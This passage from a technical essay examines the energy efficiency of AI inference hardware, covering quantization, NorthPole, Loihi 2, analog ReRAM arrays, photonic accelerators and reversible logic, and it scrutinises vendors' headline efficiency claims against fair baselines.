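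NVIDIA's laptop model, Bolt, provides some evidence for adding weights and storing each one in fewer bits. NVIDIA reports that this gave better results than using a smaller network at more bits. At 2 bits, Bolt beat the 16-bit version of Qwen 3.6, an open model with 35 billion weights, by 28.5 to 25.8 on professional tasks and by 86.4 to 83.4 on science questions, but lost by 16.9 to 19.5 on obscure knowledge. At 4 bits, the Qwen model takes up about as much memory as Bolt does at 2. The two models were also trained differently, so the number of bits explains only part of the difference in scores.

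Extra weights also take energy if the network uses them. Bolt activates 9 billion weights per token and the Qwen model 3 billion, so Bolt reads roughly 1.5 times as many bits per token despite its coarser rounding. Using fewer bits per weight without adding weights saves more energy. For Mistral Large 4, reading the active weights at 2.06 bits each would take 0.51 joules per token instead of 1.1. The multiplications would add only 0.05 joules, even at 16 bits on a Blackwell chip.

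### How a headline gain shrinks

Comparing a new chip at 4 bits with an old one at 16 makes progress look much faster than it was. These ratios come from the peak figures for NVIDIA's H100 and Rubin, launched about four years apart:

| Comparison | Gain in peak operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Rubin at 4 bits, H100 at 16 bits | 11–14 times |
| Rubin at 4 bits, H100 at 8 bits | 5–7 times |
| Both at 8 bits | 2.7–3.4 times |
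| Both at 16 bits | 1.2–1.6 times |

The 11- to 14-fold gain is the product of a 1.2- to 1.6-fold improvement in the chip and a roughly 9-fold gain from the change of format. The gain is real for a network that works equally well at 4 bits, but it is about half as large if the network would otherwise have run on an H100 at 8 bits.

The gain shrinks again when measured over a whole task. NVIDIA lists 4-bit arithmetic on its Blackwell chips as four or six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the version. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a model with 4 billion weights, reports that 4-bit training was only about 20 percent faster than 16-bit training from end to end. If the arithmetic ran four times as fast, it accounted for only about 22 percent of the original running time, and the rest went to steps that stayed at higher precision, conversions between formats and data movement.

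A single user of Mistral Large 4 would also gain less than the headline figure. If the H100 and Rubin both used 5 picojoules per bit read, each token at 16 bits would take 3.9 joules to read the active weights and, at the H100's peak efficiency, 0.07 joules to multiply by them. With 4.5-bit weights and Rubin's peak 4-bit efficiency, reading would take 1.1 joules and multiplying about 0.006. The total would fall 3.6-fold, almost exactly the reduction in bits per weight.

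## Neuromorphic and in-memory chips

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the energy needed to read it from memory. A chip can also avoid the read by computing in or beside the memory that holds the weights, much as a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. Engineers call chips that borrow from the brain neuromorphic, but the word covers three different designs, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

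| Design | How it works | Energy it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Digital near-memory chip | Small memories beside the arithmetic units hold all the weights | Reading weights from separate memory chips |
| Spiking or event-driven chip | Each unit computes only when a signal arrives | Arithmetic and memory reads for inputs that are zero |
| Analog in-memory array | Currents flow through stored conductances | Weight reads and digital multiplication |

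Even specialists sometimes confuse neuromorphic and in-memory chips. The 2024 review *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* lists IBM's NorthPole among spiking chips, although NorthPole multiplies ordinary integers and doesn't use spikes.

### Memory beside the arithmetic

NorthPole has 256 cores, each with its own arithmetic units and 0.75 megabytes of memory. The weights stay in the cores while the network runs, and only the data that pass between layers leave the chip. Together the core memories supply 13 terabytes per second, about four times what an H100 gets from its main memory.

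*Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (Modha, Akopyan and colleagues, 2023) reported that NorthPole, running an image-recognition network small enough to fit on the chip, processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU (graphics processor) made with similar 12-nanometre technology. The Next Platform, a trade publication, identifies that GPU as NVIDIA's V100. NorthPole's lead over the newer H100 was fivefold, as mentioned earlier, so most of the 25-fold gain came from comparing NorthPole with an older chip, though its manufacturing process was older than the H100's.

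Language models are a harder test because they are much larger. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, spread a model with 3 billion weights over 16 NorthPole cards. They compared it with several GPUs running the same model:

| Processor | Users served at once | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 42.2 |
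| NVIDIA L4, a low-power GPU | 64 | 19.2 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 4.8 |
| NVIDIA L4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 0.58 |

IBM's headline claim is that NorthPole is 72.7 times as efficient as an H100, but NorthPole was serving 28 users and the H100 only one. NorthPole is 2.2 times as efficient as an L4 with a full batch, although each user of the L4 then waits 47 times as long for a token. All the chips stored weights at 4 bits, but NorthPole used 4-bit activations and the GPUs used 16-bit activations. The researchers attribute NorthPole's lead mainly to its memory speed and only secondarily to precision.

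The 672-watt figure also favours NorthPole because it covers the cards but not the server that holds them. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of a complete system. It ran a model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits with 8-bit activations, on 84 cards in six servers. The system drew 10.0 kilowatts and wrote 9,552 tokens per second, counting the time to read the prompts, so each token took 1.05 joules. The 3-billion-weight model took 0.024 joules per token, counting only the cards. The larger model has 2.7 times as many weights but used 44 times as much energy per token.

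Servers and fans explain part of the difference. Each server draws 615 watts when idle, and the cards' allowance of 50 watts each totals less than half of the measured power. The rest comes largely from idle cards. The system places successive layers on successive cards, so each user's token passes down a chain of more than eighty cards and occupies only one or a few of them at a time. With 28 users, only about a third of the cards can be busy at once. More users would keep more cards busy, but their KV caches must fit in the same on-chip memory. Doubling the length of each conversation from about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens halves the number of users to 14 and roughly halves total output.

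Energy per token would be higher with a single user. One user alone on the 16-card system would receive a token every 0.5 to 1 millisecond. If the cards kept drawing 42 watts each, every token would take about 0.3 to 0.7 joules. Reading 3 billion 4-bit weights from ordinary memory at 5 picojoules per bit takes only 0.06 joules. Near-memory chips therefore save energy for one person only if the idle cores can shut down almost completely.

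Memory capacity is the other difficulty for a small device. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights needs 440 NorthPole cards in two racks. Mistral Large 4's trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would fill about 2,600 cards, not counting the memory needed for conversations. Those cards would take up nine racks, each weighing 730 kilograms when full. Newer manufacturing would bring limited gains. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired engineering, reports that the area of an SRAM cell, the six-transistor circuit that stores each bit in such chips, has barely shrunk in recent generations.

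### Computing only when a signal arrives

A neuron in the brain adds up its inputs and sends a pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. A spiking chip copies this. When a neuron fires, the chip looks up the weights on that neuron's outgoing connections and adds them to the totals of the receiving neurons. The chip does no work for neurons that don't fire. For a layer connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons, a dense calculation takes a million multiply-accumulates. If a tenth of the inputs are active and a tenth of the weights are nonzero, a spiking chip does only 10,000.

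Each event uses more energy than a step of a dense calculation, because the chip has to route a message and find the right weights instead of reading a block of them in order. If an event takes five times the energy of a dense step, the chip saves energy only when fewer than a fifth of the possible events occur.

All-or-nothing spikes can also make a chip read the same weights repeatedly, because one way to send a number is to fire that many times. If the nonzero values are spread evenly from 1 to 15, a neuron fires eight times on average for each, so the chip reads the weights eight times. A digital chip reads them once for every value, including zeros, so the spiking chip reads fewer weights only if fewer than one value in eight is nonzero. Intel's Loihi 2, the best-known spiking chip, avoids this problem by letting each message carry a number of up to 32 bits.

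Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory for up to 8,192 neurons. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (Pierro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) used it to remove background noise from speech. The network updates a fixed-size summary as each slice of sound arrives, which suits a chip whose neurons keep their own state. The researchers deleted most of the network's weights during training and used an activation function that sets negative values to zero. On the chip, the network ran with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and used 149 times less energy than an equally accurate dense network on a small GPU.

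Sparsity probably accounts for little of the 149-fold difference, because at equal accuracy Pierro and colleagues' sparse networks needed about half the computation of dense ones. The remaining factor of about 75 must come from the hardware, the precision and how efficiently the GPU was used. New sound arrived every 8 milliseconds, and a GPU running one small network at that pace is idle much of the time.

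In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran one block of a language model on one chip and estimated the figures for the whole model. The model has 370 million ternary weights and replaces attention with a running summary. Generating a token takes an estimated 405 millijoules, compared with at least 719 for 16-bit models of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, NVIDIA's small GPU module for devices.

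About a third of the model's weights are zero, so Loihi can skip the additions for them, but this doesn't save memory. Listing only the nonzero weights means recording their positions too, and for a matrix of this kind the list takes about 7.5 times as much space as storing every weight.

By these estimates, the system draws 17 watts when it writes 41.5 tokens per second, at 405 millijoules each. When it reads a prompt, it draws 25 watts and handles 6,632 tokens per second, at 3.7 millijoules each. It therefore processes 160 times as many tokens for about 50% more power. On these figures, nearly all the energy for writing a token goes to power that the chips draw whether or not any signals arrive, which event-driven computing doesn't remove. Reading all 370 million weights from ordinary memory, even at 8 bits each, would take about 15 of the 405 millijoules.

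Loihi systems are also small compared with language models. Pierro and colleagues report that the largest, Intel's Hala Point, has up to a billion neurons and 128 billion connections. Mistral Large 4 has almost eight times that many weights.

### Sparsity and weak baselines

Critics of spiking networks say that they outperform alternatives only when activity is very sparse or the alternative is badly chosen. Pierro and colleagues themselves report that Loihi 2 benefits most when at least 90 percent of the weights or activations are zero, which supports the point about sparsity. Earlier work had shown little loss of accuracy at 50 to 80 percent sparsity, but researchers know less about networks beyond 90 percent.

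*Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) describes a comparison between Loihi 2 and a Jetson baseline on recognising spoken digits. When the Jetson processed one recording at a time, it spent most of that time launching small programs at every step. Processing many recordings together cut its energy per recording by up to a factor of 20, though each result took longer.

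Abreu and colleagues also compared Loihi with an H100 and found that Loihi used at least 14 times less energy per token generated. But the H100 was generating one token at a time for one user, which left it close to idle. Its figures work out to 120 to 140 watts, a fifth of its rated power. On a 16,000-token prompt, which gave it enough work, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token and Loihi used 3.7.

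The same figures cast doubt on NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure GPU power at different batch sizes, so they assumed a fixed power for each GPU, 700 watts for the H100. If the H100 drew 130 watts with a single user, the advantage would be about 14-fold. It probably drew more than that because they ran a larger model, which would put the true advantage between 14-fold and 72.7-fold.

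Whether the GPU baseline should use batching depends on the application. A hearing aid processes one stream of sound and can't wait for others, so a GPU's poor efficiency on single streams is a good reason to use another chip there. That inefficiency is much weaker evidence that spiking is a more efficient way to compute in general.

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, accept that event-based communication and sparse computation would bring minimal benefit on GPUs, but argue that GPUs were never designed for them. Networks and hardware have developed together around dense matrix multiplication, so a method that needs different hardware looks worse than it is. This is a good reason to build dedicated chips and to ignore tests that run spiking networks on GPUs. It doesn't apply to comparisons that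 already use a dedicated chip, such as those on Loihi 2.

A better test would give each chip the kind of network that suits it and require equal accuracy. Abreu and colleagues gave each chip a suitable network, but the networks were not equally accurate. The Loihi model averaged 39.6 percent on six language tests, while Qwen2-500M, a conventional model with about a third more weights, averaged 51.1 percent.

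### Multiplying with currents

An analog array stores each weight as the conductance (current per volt) of a tiny component. The chip applies a voltage that represents the input, and the current through the component equals voltage times conductance, which is the product of the input and the weight. Components in the same column share a wire, where their currents add.

If two inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts and their weights are 10 and 20 microsiemens (millionths of an amp per volt), the currents are 1 and 4 microamps. The wire carries 5 microamps, the sum of the two products. A column of 256 components does 256 multiplications and adds the results in one step, without reading any weight.

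Many arrays use resistive memory (ReRAM), in which a strong pulse can change a cell's resistance. Olin-Ammentorp reports that researchers have separately achieved several resistance levels per cell, long endurance, stability and large-scale integration, but have struggled to combine them in one commercial-scale product. He considers flash memory an easier route for weights that rarely change. Its main weakness is that each cell wears out after a limited number of rewrites, but manufacturers already stack the cells in many layers. For a small device, this density matters more than the speed of the arithmetic, because flash could hold a large model in a few chips.

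### The price of a bit

Tkachenko argues that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy loss for analog multiplication, but this argument covers only the multiplication itself. The chip must still distinguish the result from thermal noise, and the energy this takes rises quickly with accuracy.

Suppose the answer is a voltage between 0 and V on a capacitor C.

1. Thermal motion gives the capacitor an average energy of ½kT, so the mean square of the noise voltage is kT/C.
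2. Reading the answer to B bits means telling apart 2^B levels, which are V/2^B apart.
3. If the typical noise may be at most half that spacing, kT/C must be no more than (V/2^(B+1))².
4. Rearranging gives a charging energy CV² of at least kT × 4^(B+1).

Each extra bit halves the spacing, so the noise voltage has to halve too, which takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy. At room temperature:

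| Accuracy of the reading | Least energy per reading |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4 × 10^-18 joules |
| 8 bits | 1 × 10^-15 joules |
| 12 bits | 3 × 10^-13 joules |
| 16 bits | 7 × 10^-11 joules |

Going from 4 to 8 bits raises the energy of a digital multiplication about fourfold and that of an analog reading 256-fold. Analog computing is therefore attractive only at low precision.

A column spreads the energy of one reading over all its products. With 256 rows it performs 512 operations per reading, so at 8 bits the noise minimum is 2 × 10^-18 joules per operation, about a hundredth of the minimum that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips at 4 bits. But the exact sum of 256 products of 4-bit numbers needs 16 bits, and reading all 16 would take at least 1.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, more than twice what Rubin uses. The analog advantage therefore depends on discarding about half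 the bits of every sum, which neural networks often tolerate.

Real arrays stay well above the noise minimum because of their converters, the circuits that turn digital inputs into voltages and turn the resulting currents back into digital numbers. If one 8-bit conversion takes a picojoule and is shared over 512 operations, it adds only 2 femtojoules to each. But designers often feed in an 8-bit input one bit at a time, which takes eight rounds, and split an 8-bit weight across four columns of 2-bit cells. The array then needs 32 conversions for the same 512 operations, or 63 femtojoules per operation. Rubin's 8-bit operations take 100 to 130 femtojoules, including its memory and everything else on the chip, so the extra conversions reduce the saving from more than fiftyfold to about twofold.

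A Georgia Institute of Technology design in the highlights of the 2022 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits removes the converters between arrays and passes results from one array to the next as pulses of varying length. This made it 11.6 times as energy-efficient as designs with converters. If nothing else changed, the converters had been using about 90 percent of the energy.

Olin-Ammentorp thinks analog arrays can succeed only if they avoid most of this overhead, either by staying analog throughout or by encoding numbers in the timing of signals. Digital arithmetic has meanwhile become more energy-efficient. In the survey of 170 AI accelerators that he uses, most perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, and the chips that approach or pass that level tend to be digital-style designs using 4- or 8-bit numbers. He concludes that engineers should spend less effort on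 making multiplication more efficient, which industry is already pursuing hard, and more on putting dense, inexpensive memory close to the arithmetic circuits.

### How 20.7 trillion becomes 662 trillion

The symposium's highlights also include a ReRAM chip with four computing tiles and a small general-purpose processor, built by University of Michigan researchers with the equipment maker Applied Materials. The summary lists the chip's peak efficiency as 20.7 trillion operations per second per watt "raw" and 662 trillion "normalized", which shows why analog results need careful reading.

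The normalized figure of 662 is 32 times the unnormalized 20.7. The chip did the same work with the same energy in both cases, so the normalization must have changed what counts as an operation. The summary doesn't include the method, but designers commonly count a multiplication of an 8-bit number by a 4-bit number as 8 × 4 = 32 one-bit multiplications, which would give exactly this factor. The 662 can't be compared with the 8-bit figure for a GPU. The 20.7 is about seven times the H100's peak of 2.8 trillion at 8 bits, but the H100's figure covers a whole processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the Michigan chip had to hold only a network that recognises handwritten digits.

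It identified 96.8 percent of the digits correctly. The test set, MNIST, is about thirty years old, and Olin-Ammentorp doesn't consider demonstrations on it enough to show that a technique can handle modern AI. At the same conference, researchers at the University of Tokyo reported a ferroelectric analog device that recognised speech with over 95.9 percent accuracy, but the highlights don't include an energy figure for it.

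At the same conference, NVIDIA presented a digital prototype accelerator, made with 5-nanometre technology, that reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule at 4 bits and lost only 0.7 percent in accuracy on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each 4-bit operation counts as 16 one-bit multiplications, so the chip performed about 1,500 trillion one-bit multiplications per joule, more than twice the analog chip's normalized figure.

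## Photonic accelerators

A photonic accelerator is an analog array that uses light instead of electric current. It represents numbers as the brightness of light and multiplies them as the light passes through. The accelerator still needs electronics to put the numbers in and read the results out, and the energy these electronics use largely determines whether using light saves energy overall.

### Multiplying with light

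Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe a small machine at Microsoft Research that multiplies a list of 16 numbers by a 16 × 16 grid of weights:

1. Sixteen tiny light-emitting diodes each shine with a brightness that represents one input.
2. Lenses spread the light from each diode along one row of a liquid-crystal panel.
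3. Each patch of the panel reflects a fraction of the light that reaches it, and this fraction represents the weight.
4. A detector for each column collects the light from all 16 rows and turns it into a current.

If two diodes shine 0.5 and 0.8 milliwatts onto patches that reflect 40 and 75 percent, the detector for their column receives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 milliwatts, the sum of the two products. Brightness can't be negative, so a second panel handles the negative weights and a circuit subtracts its result.

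Other designs send the light through waveguides, which are strips of silicon that work like optical fibres on a chip. The weights may be set by tiny rings that each divert light of one colour, patches that absorb part of the light, or a mesh of adjustable splitters.

### The photon-noise limit

A photonic grid with N inputs and N outputs performs N² multiply-accumulates but only has to set N light sources and read N detectors. Doubling N therefore quadruples the multiply-accumulates but only doubles the conversions between electronics and light. An electronic array shares its converters in the same way, but it also has to charge wires that get longer as the array grows.

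The light needed for each product can also fall as the sum gets longer. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that receives n photons on average will typically count about √n more or fewer, a variation called shot noise. It depends only on how many photons reach the detector, so a sum with twice as many products ideally needs half as many photons for each one, as *Optical Transformers* (2023) explains.

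To read the sum to B bits, the shot noise in n detected photons, √n, may be at most n/2^(B+1), so n must be at least 4^(B+1). The minimum energy is the same as for a voltage on a capacitor, but with the energy of a photon in place of kT. A photon of the infrared light that most photonic chips use carries about 1.3 × 10^-19 joules, or 31 kT, so shot noise sets a higher minimum energy per reading than thermal noise does. Photonic chips can make up for this only by summing more products in each reading.

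For a sum of 4,096 products, an 8-bit reading takes about 262,000 photons, or 64 per product. A 4-bit reading takes 1,024, or a quarter of a photon per product. Less than one photon per product can be enough because the detector has to measure only the total. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) describes a network that works in this range.

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) puts the shot-noise limit at between 5 × 10^-20 and 5 × 10^-18 joules per multiply-accumulate, depending on the network and the task. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, that allows 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^19 operations per joule, or 85 to 8,500 times the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips. The paper also claims that optical hardware can use less energy than the Landauer bound for a digital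 processor, which it puts at 3 × 10^-18 joules per multiply-accumulate, because multiplication by interference is reversible and the bound doesn't apply to it.

The size of that advantage depends on the assumption that a digital multiply-accumulate takes 1,000 bit operations. If each operation instead takes ten bit erasures, as Davidson and colleagues assume, the digital minimum is about 6 × 10^-20 joules, close to the lowest optical figure. The practical gain would come from light outperforming real electronic chips, which use far more energy than either minimum.

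### Converters, lasers and heaters

*Optical Transformers* notes that the electrical energy for loading and detecting data usually exceeds the optical energy. *Green Light* (2026), a paper on photonic accelerators for small devices, lists power figures for published components. A circuit that turns a 4-bit number into a voltage draws 50 milliwatts, a light detector and its amplifier draw about 4, and a circuit that turns the result back into bits 10 billion times a second draws 30. If all of them run at that speed, each input uses 5 picojoules and each output 3.4. For an N × N grid, with two operations per multiply-accumulate, this comes to about 4.2/N picojoules per operation:

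| Grid | Conversion energy per operation (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 260 |
| 64 × 64 | 66 |
| 128 × 128 | 33 |
| 256 × 256 | 16 |

NVIDIA's Rubin uses 50 to 70 femtojoules per 4-bit operation for the whole chip and its memory. A 64 × 64 photonic grid would use as much on conversion alone, excluding its lasers and memory. In the model used in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), converter power doubles with each extra bit, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 16.

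Neural networks require more conversions because they apply a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, between matrix multiplications. Beams of light normally pass through each other unchanged, so most machines turn the light into a current, apply the function electronically and generate new light. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* instead describes a chip that does the nonlinear steps optically. *Hypermultiplexed integrated photonics–based optical tensor processor* uses a laser for these steps, because a laser emits almost nothing until its input passes a threshold. The Microsoft machine uses analog electronics for them and passes its signal round a loop many times before converting it to digital form.

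Laser power also limits the size of the grid, because components absorb or scatter some of the light. In *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) calculate how much light reaches the detectors in three common designs. In one, a mesh of splitters, the light passes through up to N + 1 splitters in a row, and each removes about 5 percent. About 3 percent of the light gets through when N = 64, but only 0.1 percent when N = 128, so the lasers would have to be far brighter to give the detectors the same signal.

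A crossbar divides the light evenly among all its paths, so only 1/N² of an input's light reaches any one output. Ring designs give each input its own colour, and faster signals take up a wider band of colours. At 10 billion values per second, each input needs a band about 100 gigahertz wide, so the usual 4-terahertz telecommunications band has room for only about 40 inputs.

Holding the weights can also take a lot of power. Many adjustable splitters work by heating a short piece of waveguide, which takes about 25 milliwatts per splitter. A 128 × 128 mesh has 16,384 splitters and would draw about 410 watts just to hold its weights. Materials that hold their state without power would avoid this, but they are less mature.

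### Component size

Waveguides and the parts that steer light can't shrink much below the light's wavelength, which is about 1.5 micrometres in air and roughly a third of that in silicon. Practical parts are larger. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues allow 500 to 900 square micrometres for a weight that holds its state without power, and 900 to 4,000 for one that needs power to hold it. At the H100's density, 900 square micrometres would hold about 90,000 transistors, enough for 300 bare 4-bit multipliers.

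Zhu and colleagues argue that component density is a poor guide to speed. One waveguide can carry many colours at once, and each can carry tens of billions of values per second, so a single optical component can do the work of many transistors. This is a good argument about speed, but it doesn't solve the problem of storing the weights. At 900 square micrometres each, the trillion weights of Mistral Large 4 would cover 900 square metres of chip. A small device would have to keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them into the optical grid as needed.

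### Lightmatter and Lightelligence

In April 2025, *Nature* published results from two companies with working photonic processors. Lightmatter built a package of six chips with four photonic cores, each a 128 × 128 grid. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. Its 16-bit format gives each block of numbers one shared scale factor, much like NVIDIA's 4-bit format. The processor ran standard networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one image network kept 97.8 percent of its 32-bit accuracy without retraining.

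Dividing the speed by the power gives about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 at 16 bits. The processor's four 128 × 128 grids contain 65,536 weights, so it would reach 65.5 trillion operations per second if it used every weight once per nanosecond and Lightmatter counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation. Counting each as two operations gives 1.6 trillion per joule, slightly above the H100's figure. The H100's power also covers 80 gigabytes of memory, which makes its efficiency look lower by comparison. At best, the photonic processor roughly matches the H100, an electronic chip from 2022.

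*Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) reports that both companies' chips match electronic ones in raw performance. That is hard to reconcile with Lightmatter's chip, because the H100 is 8 to 15 times as fast at 16 bits. Each photonic core measures 14 by 25 millimetres, so the H100 does 13 to 26 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre.

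Lightmatter's processor has about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. According to Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, it uses light to broadcast the inputs and electronics to apply the weights and add up the results. The light therefore serves largely to carry data.

Lightelligence's processor, PACE, multiplies by a 64 × 64 grid of weights in about 3 nanoseconds. Its inputs are single bits, so its speed isn't comparable with that of a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers. It solves optimisation problems by feeding each result back in as the next input until the values settle. Dumé reports that it solved one such problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processors. That comparison covers speed but not energy, and these problems suit light much better than language models do because they need many small sequential steps.

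### Microsoft's projection and newer chips

The Microsoft machine stores 256 weights at 9 bits each and takes about 20 nanoseconds per pass round its loop, which gives roughly 26 billion operations per second. It recognised handwritten digits and fitted simple curves, and it could run networks of 4,096 weights by splitting them into sixteen parts.

Kalinin and colleagues also project that a machine with 100 million weights in 25 modules would perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second at 8 bits while drawing 800 watts, an efficiency of 500 trillion operations per joule. That is about 16 million times as many operations per second as the machine they built. The projection assumes that every part runs at 2 gigahertz, ten times the speed of the present diodes. They put the latest graphics processors at 4.5 trillion operations per joule, which would make the optical machine over 100 times as efficient.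 Against Rubin's 7.6 to 9.7 trillion at 8 bits, the advantage would be 50- to 65-fold.

The design also works only for networks that repeat the same calculation until their values stop changing, which took about nine passes in the tests. If an ordinary network gave an equally good answer in one pass, the advantage over Rubin would fall to about sixfold or sevenfold. Kalinin and colleagues expect the repetition to be worthwhile because it improves reasoning, but their tests on digits are too easy to show this.

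*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer chip that instead encodes both the weights and the inputs as light. Where two beams meet, they interfere, and detectors produce a current proportional to the product of the two signals. The chip has 256 × 256 such meeting points. Zhou and colleagues report 6-bit accuracy, 1,000 to 6,000 trillion operations per second, and 330 trillion operations per joule. They tested the chip with a language model of 0.5 billion weights.

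The speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second appears to come from multiplying the number of tested meeting points, 256 × 100, by the rate at which each can work. Using them all at once would take 356 light signals, but the experiment had only 64 transmitters. An 8 × 8 group did work in parallel at 7 bits, which amounts to about 15 trillion operations per second. One of the chip's designers calls the 1,000 trillion a "total potential throughput" in a talk, *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (Hamerly, 2026). The efficiency figure relies on the same parallelism, because Zhou and colleagues attribute it to sharing conversion energy among many meeting points.

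The table compares these results with NVIDIA's rated peaks, which cover the chip and its memory. It also includes *LightIN*, a programmable photonic chip with a 4 × 4 mesh that uses 1.9 picojoules per multiply-accumulate.

| Machine | Precision | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 16 bits, shared scale | 0.8–1.6 | Reported for a working processor |
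| *LightIN* | about 6 bits | 1.1 | Reported for a small prototype |
| Chip by Zhou and colleagues | 6–7 bits | 330 | Estimated for full parallel use |
| Microsoft's optical computer | 8 bits | 500 | Projected for a much larger machine |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 bits | 1.4 | Rated peak |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 8 bits | 7.6–9.7 | Rated peak |

The two figures from complete prototypes are hundreds of times lower than the estimates, and simulations that include the electronics also fall well short. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues found that ring designs could reach at most about 15 trillion operations per joule, splitter meshes 10 trillion and crossbars 0.4 trillion, with 8-bit inputs and weights equivalent to about 4 bits. They consider these assumptions optimistic. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) concludes that digital chips use the least energy per operation,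 and claims that photonic designs are faster but only competitive in efficiency.

### The case for larger grids

Photonics developers reply that today's grids are too small to show what light can do. Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, argue that as grids grow, speed and energy efficiency improve rapidly while delay increases only slowly. Lightmatter's team told Dumé that its design could grow to 512 × 512 on a single chip, which would give sixteen times as many products for four times as many conversions. If conversion used all the energy, Lightmatter's processor would become four times as efficient, reaching 3.3 to 6.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with Rubin's 1.7 to 2.2 trillion at 16 bits.

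This argument holds for the converters, but the lasers must also supply enough light as the array grows. According to *All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas*, component size and optical loss have made it hard to build arrays larger than 64 × 64. Designs such as Hamerly's avoid long chains of splitters, so they should lose less light as they grow.

A large grid also saves energy only if the machine uses each weight many times before replacing it. Loading new weights into a 128 × 128 grid for every product would take 16,384 extra conversions, which at 5 picojoules each would add 2.5 picojoules per operation, about 40 times what Rubin uses at 4 bits. The interfering-beam design converts weights during the computation, but it shares each one among up to 256 lists of inputs. A data centre can fill those lists with inputs from different users. A personal device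 generating text for its owner has one list at a time, so most of the grid would go unused.

### Moving data with light

Computers already use light to carry data between chips. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with its length, but light loses very little in a waveguide or fibre, so an optical link uses nearly all its energy on the conversions at the two ends. At 0.7 volts, a wire with the capacitance that Ho and colleagues give uses about 0.24 picojoules per bit for each centimetre, so an optical link that used 1 picojoule per bit would save energy only over distances longer than about 4 centimetres.

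Real links between chips use more elaborate electrical signals, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Silicon Photonics Chip I/O*, also point out that the gain from optical links levels off at short distances because of the conversion energy. Their chip puts the optics beside the processor and sends 64 colours of light through each fibre. They aim for less than 1 picojoule per bit and about 2 terabits per second per millimetre of chip edge. At that density, carrying all of Rubin's memory traffic would take about 76 millimetres of edge.

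Using light to link chips has much stronger support than using it for arithmetic. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* describes four racks of production hardware for linking chips, shown in 2025, but presents the company's photonic processor as a research paper. Lightmatter says that connecting millions of chips is the problem to solve today, and that data transfer would still limit efficiency even if arithmetic took almost no energy.

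Most of that benefit goes to data centres, where signals travel metres. In a pocket-sized device, the memory is at most a few centimetres from the processor. Optical arithmetic would save almost no energy there, because reading the weights uses nearly all of it when a model like Mistral Large 4 serves one user. Suppose half of the 5 picojoules per bit read went to the connection between memory and processor, and an optical link cut that half to 1 picojoule. The device would then use about 30 percent less power, although a well-designed wire might do as well over such short distances.

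## Reversible logic: computing without erasing

The Landauer bound applies only to discarded information, so a computer that discarded nothing would have no minimum heat per operation. Such a machine needs logic gates that lose no information and a way to clear its working memory without discarding information. A computing step is logically reversible if no two states of the machine lead to the same next state, so the state after the step determines the state before it.

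### Gates that lose nothing

An AND gate fails this test if it discards its inputs:

| A | B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four input pairs of an AND gate are equally likely, they carry two bits of information and the output carries only 0.81, so the gate loses about 1.19 bits each time. Telling apart the three input pairs that give 0 takes two extra bits, so a reversible AND needs at least three output bits. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) gives a general formula for this minimum.

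The Toffoli gate, named after Tommaso Toffoli of MIT, acts on three bits, A, B and C. It leaves A and B unchanged and flips C if A and B are both 1. The Fredkin gate, which Fredkin and Toffoli (1982) used as a building block in *Conservative Logic*, leaves A unchanged and swaps B and C if A is 1.

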